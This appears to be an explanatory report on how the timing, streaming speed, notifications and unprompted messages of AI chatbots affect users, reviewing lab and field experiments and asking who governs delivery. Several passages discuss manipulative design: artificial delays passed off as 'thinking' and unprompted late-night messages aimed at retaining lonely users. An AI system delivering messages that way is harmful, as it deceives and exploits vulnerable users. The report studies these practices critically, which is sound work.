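# How the Timing, Notifications and Unprompted Messages of AI Systems Affect Users, and Who Should Govern Them

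## What an AI product controls besides the model's words

The delivery of an AI system's message is everything about it except the words: when it reaches the user, through which channel, and whether the user or the system started the exchange. Suppose a chatbot writes, "You sounded worried about the interview. Do you want to talk it through?" In one case, the user has just typed at 3 p.m. that they are nervous about tomorrow's interview, and the chatbot replies with this message a second later. In another, the same message arrives as a phone notification at 1 a.m., from an app the user closed before dinner. Someone grading only the text would have to give both messages the same mark, but the user might judge them differently, because the 1 a.m. message may wake or comfort them and may start a conversation they hadn't planned.

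Every AI product involves choices like these, whether or not anyone thought hard about them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng observe in *Worth the Wait?* (2026) that product teams decide daily whether an answer appears at once, appears gradually or keeps the user waiting, and that they usually decide based on cost.

### The parts of delivery

Response latency is the wait between a user's message and the system's reply. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece as the model generates it, so researchers usually measure time to first token, the wait until the first word or word fragment appears on screen. Streaming speed is the pace at which the rest follows, and it can vary separately. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, set time to first token at 2, 9 or 20 seconds and streamed the rest at 25 tokens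 a second for everyone. *QoNext* (2025) also varies streaming speed, with three settings between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds per token, and includes a pause of 3, 5 or 7 seconds either at the start of the answer or partway through.

A product can delay a reply for reasons other than computing time. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a "deferred response", in which the system reads a message at 9:00, doesn't reply, and schedules a new decision for 9:10 about whether and how to answer. The user could mistake this delay for a slow network.

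A push notification is an alert that an app sends to a device while the user is not using the app. An AI-initiated message, also called an unprompted or proactive message, is one that does not answer a message from the user. The two often occur together, but a notification can also announce an answer the user requested an hour ago, and a chatbot can send the first message inside an app that is already open. Researchers sometimes use "proactive" more narrowly. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) reserves the word for systems that infer what the user needs and offer suggestions without an explicit prompt. A message meant only to bring the user back to the app is AI-initiated but would not be proactive in this sense.

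Delivery also covers how a conversation ends. A break reminder is a notice during a long session that suggests stopping for a while. OpenAI's version in ChatGPT shows the question "is this a good time for a break?" and a button marked "Keep chatting". A session limit stops the conversation after a set time or number of messages, even if the user wants to continue.

### Separating delivery from words

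Write x for the text of a message and d for its delivery, and let Y(x, d) be what the user does afterwards: reply, open the app, ask a second question, go back to sleep. The effect of changing the delivery from d0 to d1 is then

Y(x, d1) − Y(x, d0)

with the same x in both terms. Nobody can observe both terms for one person at one moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) explains it with HeartSteps, a walking app without a chatbot: a person either gets the prompt to walk or does not, and only one of the two step counts ever exists. Researchers get round the problem by assigning d at random and comparing averages.

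Chen and colleagues found a public website that had randomly varied how answers were delivered. At compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture, visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, a random draw determined whether the visitor watched a fresh answer stream in or got a stored answer from that model in a fraction of a second. For 265 texts, the researchers could compare how visitors judged the same text under each kind of delivery. The text won 57% of its decisive votes (those that were not ties) when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once, a delivery effect of 28 percentage points. Visitors also called the text incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

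The arena could store a text only after streaming it, so each text was always streamed before it was shown from storage. But in the draw's comparison of fresh and stored answers to the same prompt, the gap was 25.8 points, with a standard error of 4.4, so the order of showing probably explains little. Without a random draw like this, x and d tend to vary together. Long answers take longer to generate, and difficult questions get long answers, so a correlation between waiting and satisfaction is weak evidence of how waiting affects satisfaction.

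AI-initiated messages are harder to study. The obvious experiment sends a message to some users and nothing to others, but those groups differ in two ways at once: one of them read some words, and the same one heard from the system at all. Let Y(silence) stand for what users do when no message comes, and let x0 be some bland text, such as "Hello", that arrives in the same way as x. Then

Y(x, d) − Y(silence) = [Y(x, d) − Y(x0, d)] + [Y(x0, d) − Y(silence)]

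The first bracket is the effect of the words, and the second is roughly the effect of contact. Comparing the message with silence measures only their sum. To separate the two effects, the experiment needs another group that receives x0, and even then the separation is imperfect because "Hello" is itself a word.

Much of the statistical methodology for notification trials starts from that mixed comparison. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) covers trials that repeatedly randomise each participant among several types of message and no message. It defines a type's effect as the expected outcome if that type is sent now, minus the expected outcome if nothing is sent, with no further messages in either case until the outcome is measured. Subtracting one type's effect from another's at the same moment cancels the no-message outcome. If the two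 types carried the same words through different channels, the difference would be due to delivery alone. The definition also makes each effect relative to the trial's message schedule, so an estimate from an app that sends one alert a day may not hold for an app that sends ten.

A simpler design sends everyone the same text and randomises only the hour, or only the sender's name. Both groups are contacted with the same words, so any difference between them is due to delivery. This design is limited because the meaning of some texts depends on when they arrive. In Yang's example, a system plans to send "Good luck with your interview today!" the next morning, but the user meanwhile reports that the interview is off. The text hasn't changed, but a kind message has become a careless one. An experiment that holds the text fixed will count this as an effect of timing, which seems right, but it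 means that a result for one message may not apply to another.

### The path of one message

Several parties influence the 1 a.m. alert. The model developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the company that offers the product to users, and it may also be the model developer. The platform is the operating system, app store or messaging service through which the product reaches the user. The settings on the user's own device also affect the alert.

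A model does not run between conversations unless some software starts it, so the alert begins with the operator's scheduler. This step is unusually easy to inspect in OpenClaw, software that runs a language model as a personal assistant. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation includes a job named "Proactive check", which runs the model every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies a different interval. The model reads its notes and either writes a message or returns the code NO_REPLY, in which case the software sends nothing. Other settings restrict the check to certain hours and choose where the message goes. An earlier version of OpenClaw also showed the user a typing indicator during a check, if the messaging service allowed it, so the user could see signs of a message before the model had decided to send one.

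People who run OpenClaw for themselves are both operator and user, and can edit all of these settings. In a commercial companion chatbot (one offered for, or capable of, a continuing social or emotional relationship with the user), the company controls how often the model runs unprompted, during which hours, and with what instructions. The user sees only as much of this as the company chooses to show.

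The model developer shapes what the model writes once it is activated and how readily it stays silent. Developers and hosting companies also set a minimum response time. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports tests of two models, one of them through two different hosts. The median wait for the first characters was 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without. The wait depended mainly on the model and the provider, and hardly on the user's device or the number of simultaneous chats. An operator who rents a model can therefore add delay freely, but can get below the minimum only by changing the model or host, or by replaying stored answers.

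The alert then reaches the platform, which applies its own rules. Google's Android Developers site defines a notification as a message that Android displays outside the app's own interface. Android cuts the text to one line by default, so the platform can affect which words the user reads. Since Android 15, it has also turned down the sound and vibration of alerts that come in quick succession, for up to two minutes. Every notification must belong to a channel, a category such as "new comments", and each channel has an importance level that determines whether its alerts pop up, make a sound or arrive quietly. The app sets that level when it creates the channel, and after that only the user can change it, according to Android Developers' *Create and manage notification channels*. The app can still read the user's choice, suggest a different one and open the settings page. It may also create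 a new channel for a new type of message.

Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel* similarly gives four levels, from passive, which adds the alert to a list without lighting the screen, to critical, which plays a sound even on a muted phone. An alert set to *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.timeSensitive* can break through Focus, the iPhone's mode for limiting interruptions, until the user turns that ability off.

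Users mostly decide whether a message interrupts them, because they can silence a channel, hide alerts on the lock screen or turn on Do Not Disturb. These controls don't change when the operator sends messages or how quickly replies appear inside the app. They also mean that users may not experience a message when or how the operator intended. With Do Not Disturb on, a message sent at 1 a.m. makes no sound, and the user might find it at breakfast. The operator's records still list it at 1 a.m., so researchers using those records would count it as a night-time contact.

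### Timers and agents that choose their moment

A fixed schedule sends a message at a set time. ChatGPT's Tasks feature works this way when a user asks for the news every morning at 7, while Pulse, a later feature, leaves more of the initiative to the system, as VentureBeat reported. An agent that chooses its own timing gets repeated opportunities to write and decides each time whether to do so. In Yang's interview case, a timer would send the good-luck message despite the cancellation. Yang's design keeps future messages in a queue and has the system check each one against the latest state of the conversation before sending it. For follow-ups further ahead, the queue holds only a note to reconsider, without any message text.

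A timer still determines how often the agent gets to choose, and someone has to set it. A model that wakes every 30 minutes has 48 chances a day to send a message. If it wrongly chose to write on 2% of them, the user would receive about one needless message a day. At five-minute intervals, the same model would send nearly six. Yang's design also lets whoever configures it limit how long the agent can stay silent. When that limit runs out, the next valid decision must produce a message, provided that outside rules permit contact. The system still chooses the words, but it can no longer choose to stay quiet. Yang leaves the outside rules, such as quiet hours and caps on frequency, to policies beyond the framework.

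*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose when to speak, with the messages fixed in advance to isolate timing. The study had 89 people hold group chats, write 384 factual messages that could have helped their discussions, and mark when each message would have been most welcome and when it would have been acceptable. When 15 models could see the whole transcript, they matched at least one participant's ideal point 57.8% of the time. When they saw the conversation one turn at a time and had to commit without knowing what followed, they did so only 19.0% of the time, and 46.4% of their placements came before any participant would have accepted the message. Outsiders doing the same live task scored 23.7%, so it is hard for people too. The models' reasoning seems more specific to them. In 92.8% of their recorded justifications for speaking, they relied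 solely on the message's relevance to the current turn, and they weighed the option of waiting in 0.14%.

These were chats among two to four people, and the participants judged the timing in hindsight, without ever having been interrupted. It is a plausible guess that a companion chatbot deciding whether to write at night might show the same haste, since it could easily find something relevant to say about someone's worries.

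### Why delivery is an alignment question

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with the intentions and interests of the people they affect. Much of the checking is done by text-based evaluation, which scores a model only on the words in a transcript. The sentence about the interview would pass such a test because it is warm and accurate and leaves the choice with the user. An operator could put the model that wrote it into a product that sends the sentence at 1 a.m. because lonely people answer at that hour, and the model's scores would not change. Such a motive is plausible, since guidelines for a Meta project on unprompted chatbot messages listed user retention among the project's aims, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

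When messages go out on a fixed schedule, bad timing can reasonably be seen as an ordinary product design problem, which apps had long before chatbots. The fault lies mostly with whoever set the schedule, and the model has little to do with it. Increasingly, though, assistants act before the user asks, and the model picks the moment. Timing is then as much a part of the model's behaviour as its wording, and training can improve it or make it worse. Delivery can also distort judgments about the model itself. If visitors to an arena rate the same text lower when it appears at once, the ranking based on their votes partly measures how the arena showed the answers.

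A product can use the same controls to remind users to take a break, so a delay or unprompted message is not suspect in itself. The first question is how much delivery affects users, and which users, when the words stay the same. The second is whether text-based evaluations and model specifications, which are developers' published descriptions of how their models should behave, cover those effects at all. The third is who should be responsible for a message's timing, since the model developer, the operator, the platform and the user each control a different part of its delivery, and where a regulator should step in.

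## Laboratory experiments on how fast a chatbot answers

Response latency is the easiest part of delivery to study in a laboratory, because a researcher can delay an answer by a few seconds and see whether people judge it differently. Designers long had little reason to think a delay would help. The older research on computer response times that Tan and colleagues review produced the rule of thumb that a response feels instant at about 0.1 seconds, while users keep their train of thought at about 1 second and lose attention at about 10 seconds.

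Experiments from before today's chatbots found mixed effects of slower responses. Chen and colleagues describe work by Buell and Norton (2011), who built simulated travel and dating websites. People valued the service more when they waited and watched a display of the search than when identical results appeared at once, an effect known as the labor illusion. Even with the display, people tended to value the service less as the wait grew. Efendić and colleagues (2020) found that people judged an algorithm's predictions less accurate when they came slowly, seemingly because people think prediction is easy for a machine and give it no credit for effort. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people judged slower algorithmic advice more accurate.

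### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far with a modern chatbot. Their final sample was 240 adults in the United States who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each person had one wait time before the first token (2, 9 or 20 seconds) and did one kind of task, either creation or advice. The creation group wrote a slogan, suggested activities for distracted students and filled in the missing middle of an article. The advice group helped a coworker who couldn't focus at home, looked for gaps in a memo comparing a promotion with a job offer, and improved an email to a friend who wanted to become an artist. Everyone used GPT-4o through a chat window that showed a pulsing cursor during the wait.

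The length of the wait had no significant effect on any of the six actions the software logged: sending a new prompt, editing an old one, regenerating an answer, copying, pasting and starting a new chat. The kind of task did affect the number of prompts people sent, which averaged 6.20 for creation and 5.14 for advice. Almost a fifth of the people who waited 20 seconds for each answer later said they had noticed no delay.

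People's opinions of the answers varied slightly with the wait. On a 7-point scale, they rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after waits of 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9 and was lower at 20, but only the difference between 2 and 9 seconds was statistically significant. There was no detectable difference in trust, the other four ratings or any of six measures of workload.

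To judge the size of the thoughtfulness effect, divide the difference between 2 and 9 seconds by the typical spread of the ratings. The standard deviations were 1.18 and 0.90, and the groups were almost equal in size, so

(6.09 − 5.76) / √((1.18² + 0.90²) / 2) ≈ 0.33 / 1.05 ≈ 0.31

This effect is small. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the 9-second group would give a higher rating than one from the 2-second group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the wait made no difference. The 59% figure is rough because the ratings bunch near the top of the scale.

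The study also tested 19 outcomes: six actions, seven ratings and six workload scales. If latency affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%, and the chance of two or more would be about 25%. Tan and colleagues' correction for multiple tests covers the comparisons between waits within a single outcome. The thoughtfulness result (p = 0.007) barely passes a stricter threshold that allows for the seven ratings and fails one that allows for all 19 outcomes. Usefulness (p = 0.028) fails both. The thoughtfulness effect seems plausible but needs replication, and the 9-second peak in usefulness seems to be only a hint.

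Another weakness is that the researchers dropped 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over the assigned time. A connection delay of half a second would exceed that limit in the 2-second group but fall well within it in the other two, so the exclusions may have been uneven. This weakens the randomisation, although there is no obvious reason it would make the remaining people in the 2-second group judge thoughtfulness more harshly.

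### Experiments in which waiting did harm

Other experiments found larger effects, often in the opposite direction. In *From Seconds to Sentiments*, Kim, Shams and Kim (2025) showed 214 university students a video of a customer booking a hotel room through a chatbot that replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds. Without a typing indicator (the animated dots that suggest someone is writing), satisfaction averaged 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies, 5.62 at 5 seconds and 4.40 at 20 seconds. With the indicator, the 20-second version averaged 5.45. The drop of more than a point without the indicator is several times the size of Tan and colleagues' effect. But viewers of the 20-second version watched a three-minute video, while others watched one lasting 52 seconds, and they had no work of their own to think about while they waited.

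In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, 164 people watched a chatbot respond to an angry customer's complaint about extra charges. When the chatbot showed no sympathy, viewers' willingness to use such a chatbot was 4.43 with instant replies and 3.25 with 20-second replies. When it expressed sympathy, willingness was 4.44 with instant replies and 5.80 with 5-second replies. Compared with showing no sympathy, expressing it made almost no difference when replies were instant, but raised willingness by more than a point and a half when they took 5 seconds. Kim and colleagues suggest that instant sympathy looks insincere. The result comes from a single question and six groups of about 27 people each, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

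People seem less tolerant of delay in spoken conversation. Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. The characters answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When nothing filled the silence, people rated the slowest characters as less engaging and less competent than the fastest, and were less willing to talk to them again. Of the 54 people, 31 chose a 1.5-second character as their favourite, and 33 chose a 6.5-second character as their least favourite. Adding a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made the response seem quicker but did not significantly improve any other rating. A loading icon with a sound did not significantly improve any rating.

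Differences in study design may explain part of the gap between this result and Tan and colleagues'. Each person in the virtual reality experiment experienced all three delays in one session and could compare a slow character with a fast one, whereas each person in Tan and colleagues' experiment experienced only one speed.

Two experiments suggest that the effect of a delayed reply depends on the user. Wang and Lo (2025), in *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience*, recruited 160 people in Taiwan, some aged 18 to 23 and others 56 to 81. For five days they chatted with four AI characters, which replied either instantly or after a random delay of 10 to 60 seconds. (The paper gives "instant" as 0.1 seconds in one place and about 3 seconds in another.) With the delay, young adults' satisfaction fell from 4.11 to 3.29 and older adults' rose from 3.89 to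 4.20.

Wang and Lo conclude that older adults preferred the delayed replies, but their data provide stronger evidence that young adults disliked long delays. The published averages and standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.30 for the older adults' gain of 0.31, so it could easily be chance. The young adults' drop of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.26 and is much less likely to be chance. Older adults also said they were about equally likely to use either version again, so they may simply not have minded the long delays.

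The other experiment, from 2022, is one that Chen and colleagues review. Its 202 participants came from a university's student pool and asked a chatbot about cheaper phone plans. The chatbot replied either almost instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Among people who had never used a chatbot, the delay raised social presence, the feeling of contact with another person, by about 0.7 points on a 7-point scale. Among people who had used one, it lowered social presence by about 0.5 points, so averaging the two groups together would have hidden most of the effect.

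### The speed of the text itself

Once an answer starts, how fast the text appears also affects users. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine they were writing with an AI tool and to watch it complete a passage. The text appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute with the letters arriving backwards or in random order. The researchers assigned texts to speeds at random, so they expected people to see no difference in quality.

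Participants rated the text highest, and found it most comfortable to read, at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than ordinary reading. The presentation style accounted for about 19% of the variation in comfort but about 2% of the variation in perceived quality. Text shown at 160 or 600 words a minute seemed more human than text shown at 6,000. In their comments, some participants attributed qualities to the writing that came from the way the text was displayed. One wrote that the faster versions "often lacked depth", and others found the randomly ordered text more creative, even though different people had seen different texts at each speed.

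The French arena that Chen and colleagues studied is the extreme case, since its stored answers appeared in full within a fraction of a second. Part of their disadvantage might have come from the contrast with an answer still being written beside them. Visitors' thumbs-up reactions can be used to test this because each applies to a single answer. A stored answer got 3.0 percentage points fewer thumbs-up than usual beside a fresh one and 1.4 points fewer when both answers were stored, so the contrast accounted for only part of the penalty.

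People may penalize text that appears all at once because it looks as if little work went into it, or because it is harder to read and they skim it. The penalty was 19 points for pairs of answers averaging under 300 characters and 48 points for pairs averaging over 1,500, which fits the skimming explanation. However, Chen and colleagues found no clear trend when they replaced actual length with expected length, based on the model's earlier answers to the same prompt.

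### Effort, expectations and apparent faults

Many users say they see a delay as a sign of effort. Tan and colleagues asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it affected them, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. People gave similar accounts in *Watching AI Think* (2026), which tested chatbots that displayed their thinking. Those who talked to a chatbot built for emotional support felt that it was pausing to think about them, while those who talked to an expert-style chatbot thought it was using the time to work on a better suggestion.

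Longer waits do not consistently improve users' opinions of a chatbot, although they should if users give credit for effort. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, perceived thoughtfulness rose between 2 and 9 seconds but barely changed between 9 and 20, and trust did not change. In virtual reality, perceived competence fell with longer waits. Chen and colleagues also found no benefit from slowness when congestion at the companies running the models slowed streamed answers. Their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the vote for each doubling of response time.

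That last result contradicts Tan and colleagues less than it seems to. The arena shows both answers together once both models have begun, so a late first word delays both equally. Votes can therefore reflect differences in how fast the answers were written, but not in how soon they started, which is what Tan and colleagues varied. Effort might still matter if users can see it, since people using Buell and Norton's websites gave credit for visible work and little or none for the extra time. A streamed answer already shows work in progress. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, users saw only a pulsing cursor during the wait, and it is unclear whether that was enough to convey effort.

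Another explanation, expectancy violations theory, is that people react when a reply's timing differs from what they expected. This fits the 2022 experiment, since people who have only chatted with humans would find an instant reply strange. It also fits the results from young adults in Taiwan. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) found something similar with 194 people online. A short text justifying the chatbot's speed raised trust and perceived transparency when replies were immediate, perhaps because an instant reply seemed to need explaining. The text had no effect when the delay depended on the length of the answer.

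Expectations can explain almost any result after the fact. Everyone in Tan and colleagues' experiment used AI regularly, so by the logic of the 2022 experiment a delay should have counted against the chatbot. Regular users may since have grown used to models that take time to reason, but researchers in these experiments mostly inferred expectations from age or past use of chatbots. A better test would be to ask people beforehand how long they expect to wait and check whether their answers predict their reactions.

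A long silence can also look like a fault. One person who waited 20 seconds for advice told Tan and colleagues that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off", and 14% of those who had noticed a delay mentioned technical problems. If this is why long waits do harm, a sign of activity should remove most of the harm, and in Kim and colleagues' hotel video it did. The pulsing cursor might also explain why 20-second waits did so little harm in Tan and colleagues' experiment. In virtual reality, though, neither the icon nor the spoken fillers significantly improved ratings of competence, even though the 6.5-second wait was much shorter. Fear of a fault is probably a minor reason why delays do harm in spoken conversation. Gaps between human speakers usually last less than a second, so a longer silence is awkward even when the equipment clearly works.

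These explanations may apply to different lengths of wait. In typed chat, users can take a pause of a few seconds as a sign that the chatbot is thinking, while 20 seconds with nothing on screen suggests a fault. In speech, even a delay of a few seconds seems to cause problems. This guess fits the results, but none of these experiments tested enough different delays to show how users' reactions change as the wait gets longer.

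### Pauses that make people check

A pause can also come after the answer, before the user can act on it. This is meant to reduce over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Some make people write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, and others make them wait. They come from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

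*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested the effect of a delay on its own. When a participant's trust in the AI rose above 8 out of 10, the software showed the AI's recommendation but blocked the final decision for 10 seconds. This reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. In the same experiment, when trust fell below 5, the software displayed a message for 10 seconds saying that the AI was thinking before it showed the recommendation. This second delay was meant to stop people from rejecting good advice, but it didn't work.

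So a 10-second wait helped when people already had the advice in front of them, but not when they had nothing to check. The comparison is imperfect, because the two waits appeared at different levels of trust and targeted opposite errors. But it fits Tan and colleagues' finding that only five of the 140 people who had noticed a delay described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions. This suggests that few users spend the wait checking.

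More time after the advice does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide and tended to accept more wrong advice. They chose to take that time, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of an imposed pause, but it suggests that deliberating leads some people to agree with the AI.

Forcing people to stop can annoy them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research in which the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Pauses also add up. Someone who makes 60 decisions an hour would spend 10 minutes waiting if each one triggered a 10-second pause. Pausing only when trust is high, as *Adjust for Trust* did, reduces the waiting but requires measuring trust as people work.

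Attempts to replicate these results have been mixed. *Adjust for Trust* extends the finding by Buçinca and colleagues that forcing functions reduce over-reliance, reporting that they help most when trust is high. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern holds elsewhere, forced pauses may be least effective for some of the people who most need them.

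Nearly all of this evidence concerns single decisions with a right answer. According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody appears to have tested forcing functions as a defence against manipulative design over several turns of conversation with an AI. The results may also not apply to companion chatbots, because they rarely give advice that a user can judge right or wrong within 10 seconds.

### Whether an artificial delay deceives users

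Suppose a model can answer in one second, but the operator holds every reply for nine seconds because tests show that users find slower replies more thoughtful. Some users will mistake the delay for thinking, and the operator will benefit from their mistake. Users can't easily discover this because they don't see the true processing time. Tan and colleagues point to a taxonomy of deceptive design that calls this "performative deliberation". They also worry that beginners would be harmed more because they are more likely than experts to trust slow answers too much. In an emergency, even a short artificial delay could be dangerous, even if the user knew it was artificial.

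A defender could say the delay corrects a mistake users would otherwise make. In the French arena, for example, developers wrote code to release stored answers in about fifteen pieces with small pauses, to "mimic real streaming behavior". A fault cut most of the pauses short, so the text appeared almost at once, and visitors then called the same words incorrect more often. Had the pauses worked, visitors might have judged the text more fairly, but they would also have thought they were watching a model write an answer that was already finished. Designers call this benevolent deception, and whether it is acceptable seems to depend partly on whether an honest method would have had the same effect.

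The obvious way to use a delay honestly is to disclose it. Tan and colleagues argue that when a delay is meant to influence how people interpret an answer, users should be able to see this or control it. A notice might read, "This assistant waits a few seconds before it shows an answer", next to a switch that turns the wait off. Disclosure would remove the deception, but it might also remove the benefit. If the answer seems thoughtful only because people think the machine is working, the effect should shrink once they know the wait is artificial. Tan and colleagues explained the purpose of their experiment only after people had given their ratings, so their data can't be used to tell whether this happens. Zhang and colleagues' data can't either, because their text justified the delay rather than admitting it was artificial. A label such as "Analyzing your request" during an artificial wait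 would make the deception worse.

A useful test of a delay is whether it would still serve its purpose if users knew exactly why it was there. A 10-second pause after advice probably passes, because it is meant to make people check the advice and the operator can say so on the screen. Streaming at reading speed also passes, since the text is comfortable to read whatever the reader believes about the machine. Operators can have an honest commercial motive for it too. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) estimates that they could save computing resources by matching the speed of the text to how fast people read. Holding back a finished answer to make it seem wiser probably fails, although confirming this would take an experiment in which users are told the reason for the delay.

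### What a single session cannot show

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. The typical participant in Tan and colleagues' study finished in 25 minutes, and Kim and colleagues' longest video lasted about three minutes. Paid participants also have to finish their tasks, so they have little chance to show impatience by leaving. That could be why latency changed none of the actions that Tan and colleagues logged.

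People who use chatbots for their own reasons do seem to leave when answers are slow. In 324,029 conversations at the French arena, each doubling of the first wait lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 22%, and most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of waits. Chen and colleagues also examined about 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a site that offered free access in exchange for permission to collect conversations. Replies slowed by congestion also made people less likely to continue. A laboratory experiment could therefore find that a delay improves opinions of the answers and miss that it drives some people away.

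Even these field data measure only whether a person continues the same conversation. Fast replies might be more likely than slow ones to create a habit, which would show up as people returning the next day or opening the chatbot in every idle moment. Wang and Lo's experiment lasted five days, but its chatbot sent reminders at 9 a.m., 2 p.m. and 7 p.m., and participants had agreed to talk to it daily, so it couldn't show who would have come back without being asked. First reactions to speed may also fade, since Tan and colleagues expect people to stop seeing quick answers as shallow once they get used to fast models. To test whether speed affects habit, researchers would have to give each person one response speed for several weeks, without requiring conversations or sending reminders, and count the days on which people opened the chatbot.

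## Field trials of notifications, break reminders and time limits

Researchers have followed people for weeks to learn how notifications and time limits change their behaviour, mostly in trials of phones in general, health apps, learning apps and social media. Few of these trials involved AI chatbots, so applying the results to AI products is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for effects that depend on a phone buzzing at a bad moment, but riskier for effects that depend on what the message says, because a chatbot can write about a user's own worries and then continue the conversation.

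### Randomising each message

In a micro-randomised trial, software randomly decides whether to send each message, so the same person gets a message at some moments and not at others. The walking app HeartSteps ran such a trial for six weeks with 44 adults. Participants chose five times of day, about two and a half hours apart, as decision points. At each one, the app first checked whether a message was suitable. It sent nothing to someone who was already walking, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a later analysis of the HeartSteps data. If a message was suitable, the app randomly chose whether to suggest walking, suggest a break from sitting, or send nothing. A wearable tracker counted the person's steps for the next 30 minutes, and the researchers compared the average count after a message with the average after no message.

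Five decision points a day for 42 days make 210 per person, or up to 9,240 for all 44 participants. A trial of this size can therefore detect effects that an ordinary trial with 22 people in each group would probably miss.

A suggestion of either kind added 35 steps to an average of 253, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, and suggestions to stop sitting had no detectable effect. The effect declined steeply during the trial. At the start, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps (66%), and a suggestion to walk added 271, more than doubling the count. If the overall effect fell in a straight line from 167 steps and averaged 35, it reached zero after just under four weeks.

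*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* also reports a fading effect. In DIAMANTE, a six-week student study, motivational texts raised daily step counts, but by less as time went on. The reason is unclear. People may stop reading messages that all look alike, or they may be most motivated in the first week of any trial. Some people never interact with the app at all, and the later analysis of HeartSteps excluded 10 of 37 participants for this reason.

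The design works well for questions about the next half hour but is much weaker for questions about habits. Someone who walks at 3 p.m. after a prompt may skip an evening walk, which would fall outside the 30-minute count. An operator who randomised a companion chatbot's messages in this way could find out whether a message gets a quick reply, but would have to give different people different message policies for months to find out whether the messages make users dependent.

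### Alerts that arrive as the screen lights up

Marketers tend to assume that the best time to send an alert is when the user is already looking at the phone. *Not So Timely* (2025) tests this assumption with data from a large Chinese company that delivers push alerts for many apps. Nobody randomised these alerts, so the study relies on two quasi-experiments, in which quirks of the system came close to randomising them.

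A regression discontinuity design compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Suppose a school gives free tutoring to every pupil who scores below 50 on a test. Pupils who scored 49 and 51 are nearly identical, so if those who scored 49 do better the next year, the tutoring is the likely reason. In the Chinese data, the cutoff was the edge of a "listening window", apparently a period when the software waits to send an alert until the user's screen lights up. Users just inside and just outside the window should have been alike in everything except how their alert arrived. Alerts sent when the screen lit up reduced users' use of the app that day.

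The other quasi-experiment used signals from several apps. Sometimes a user's screen had come on moments before an app requested an alert from the platform, and the length of that gap was close to random. Alerts that arrived one to two minutes after the screen came on produced significantly more engagement than instant ones. *Not So Timely* suggests that an instant alert feels intrusive. Another possible explanation is that people pick up a phone to do something specific and finish it within a minute or two.

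*Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) seems to contradict this. Its participants completed about 82% of the health prompts that arrived with the screen on and about 85% of those that arrived with the phone unlocked, higher rates than when the screen was off or the phone was locked. But these rates measure responses to the prompts themselves, while the Chinese result concerns use of the app over a whole day. A user could deal with an alert because it is in the way and then avoid the app that sent it. The data on health prompts are also observational, and people holding a phone find it easier to respond to anything.

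This makes a user being on their phone a doubtful sign that it is a good time for an AI assistant to message them. But the Chinese study measured success by how much people used the app, so it can't show that the short delay left them better off. An operator could use the same finding to make unwanted messages more effective.

### Batching or silencing alerts

People who want fewer interruptions can have their phone collect alerts and deliver them in batches, or turn alerts off. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested both with 237 smartphone owners in India, most of them employed men. After a normal week, an Android app controlled everyone's notifications for two weeks. One group got them as usual, one every hour, one at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., and one got none. Participants could still open any app to look for messages.

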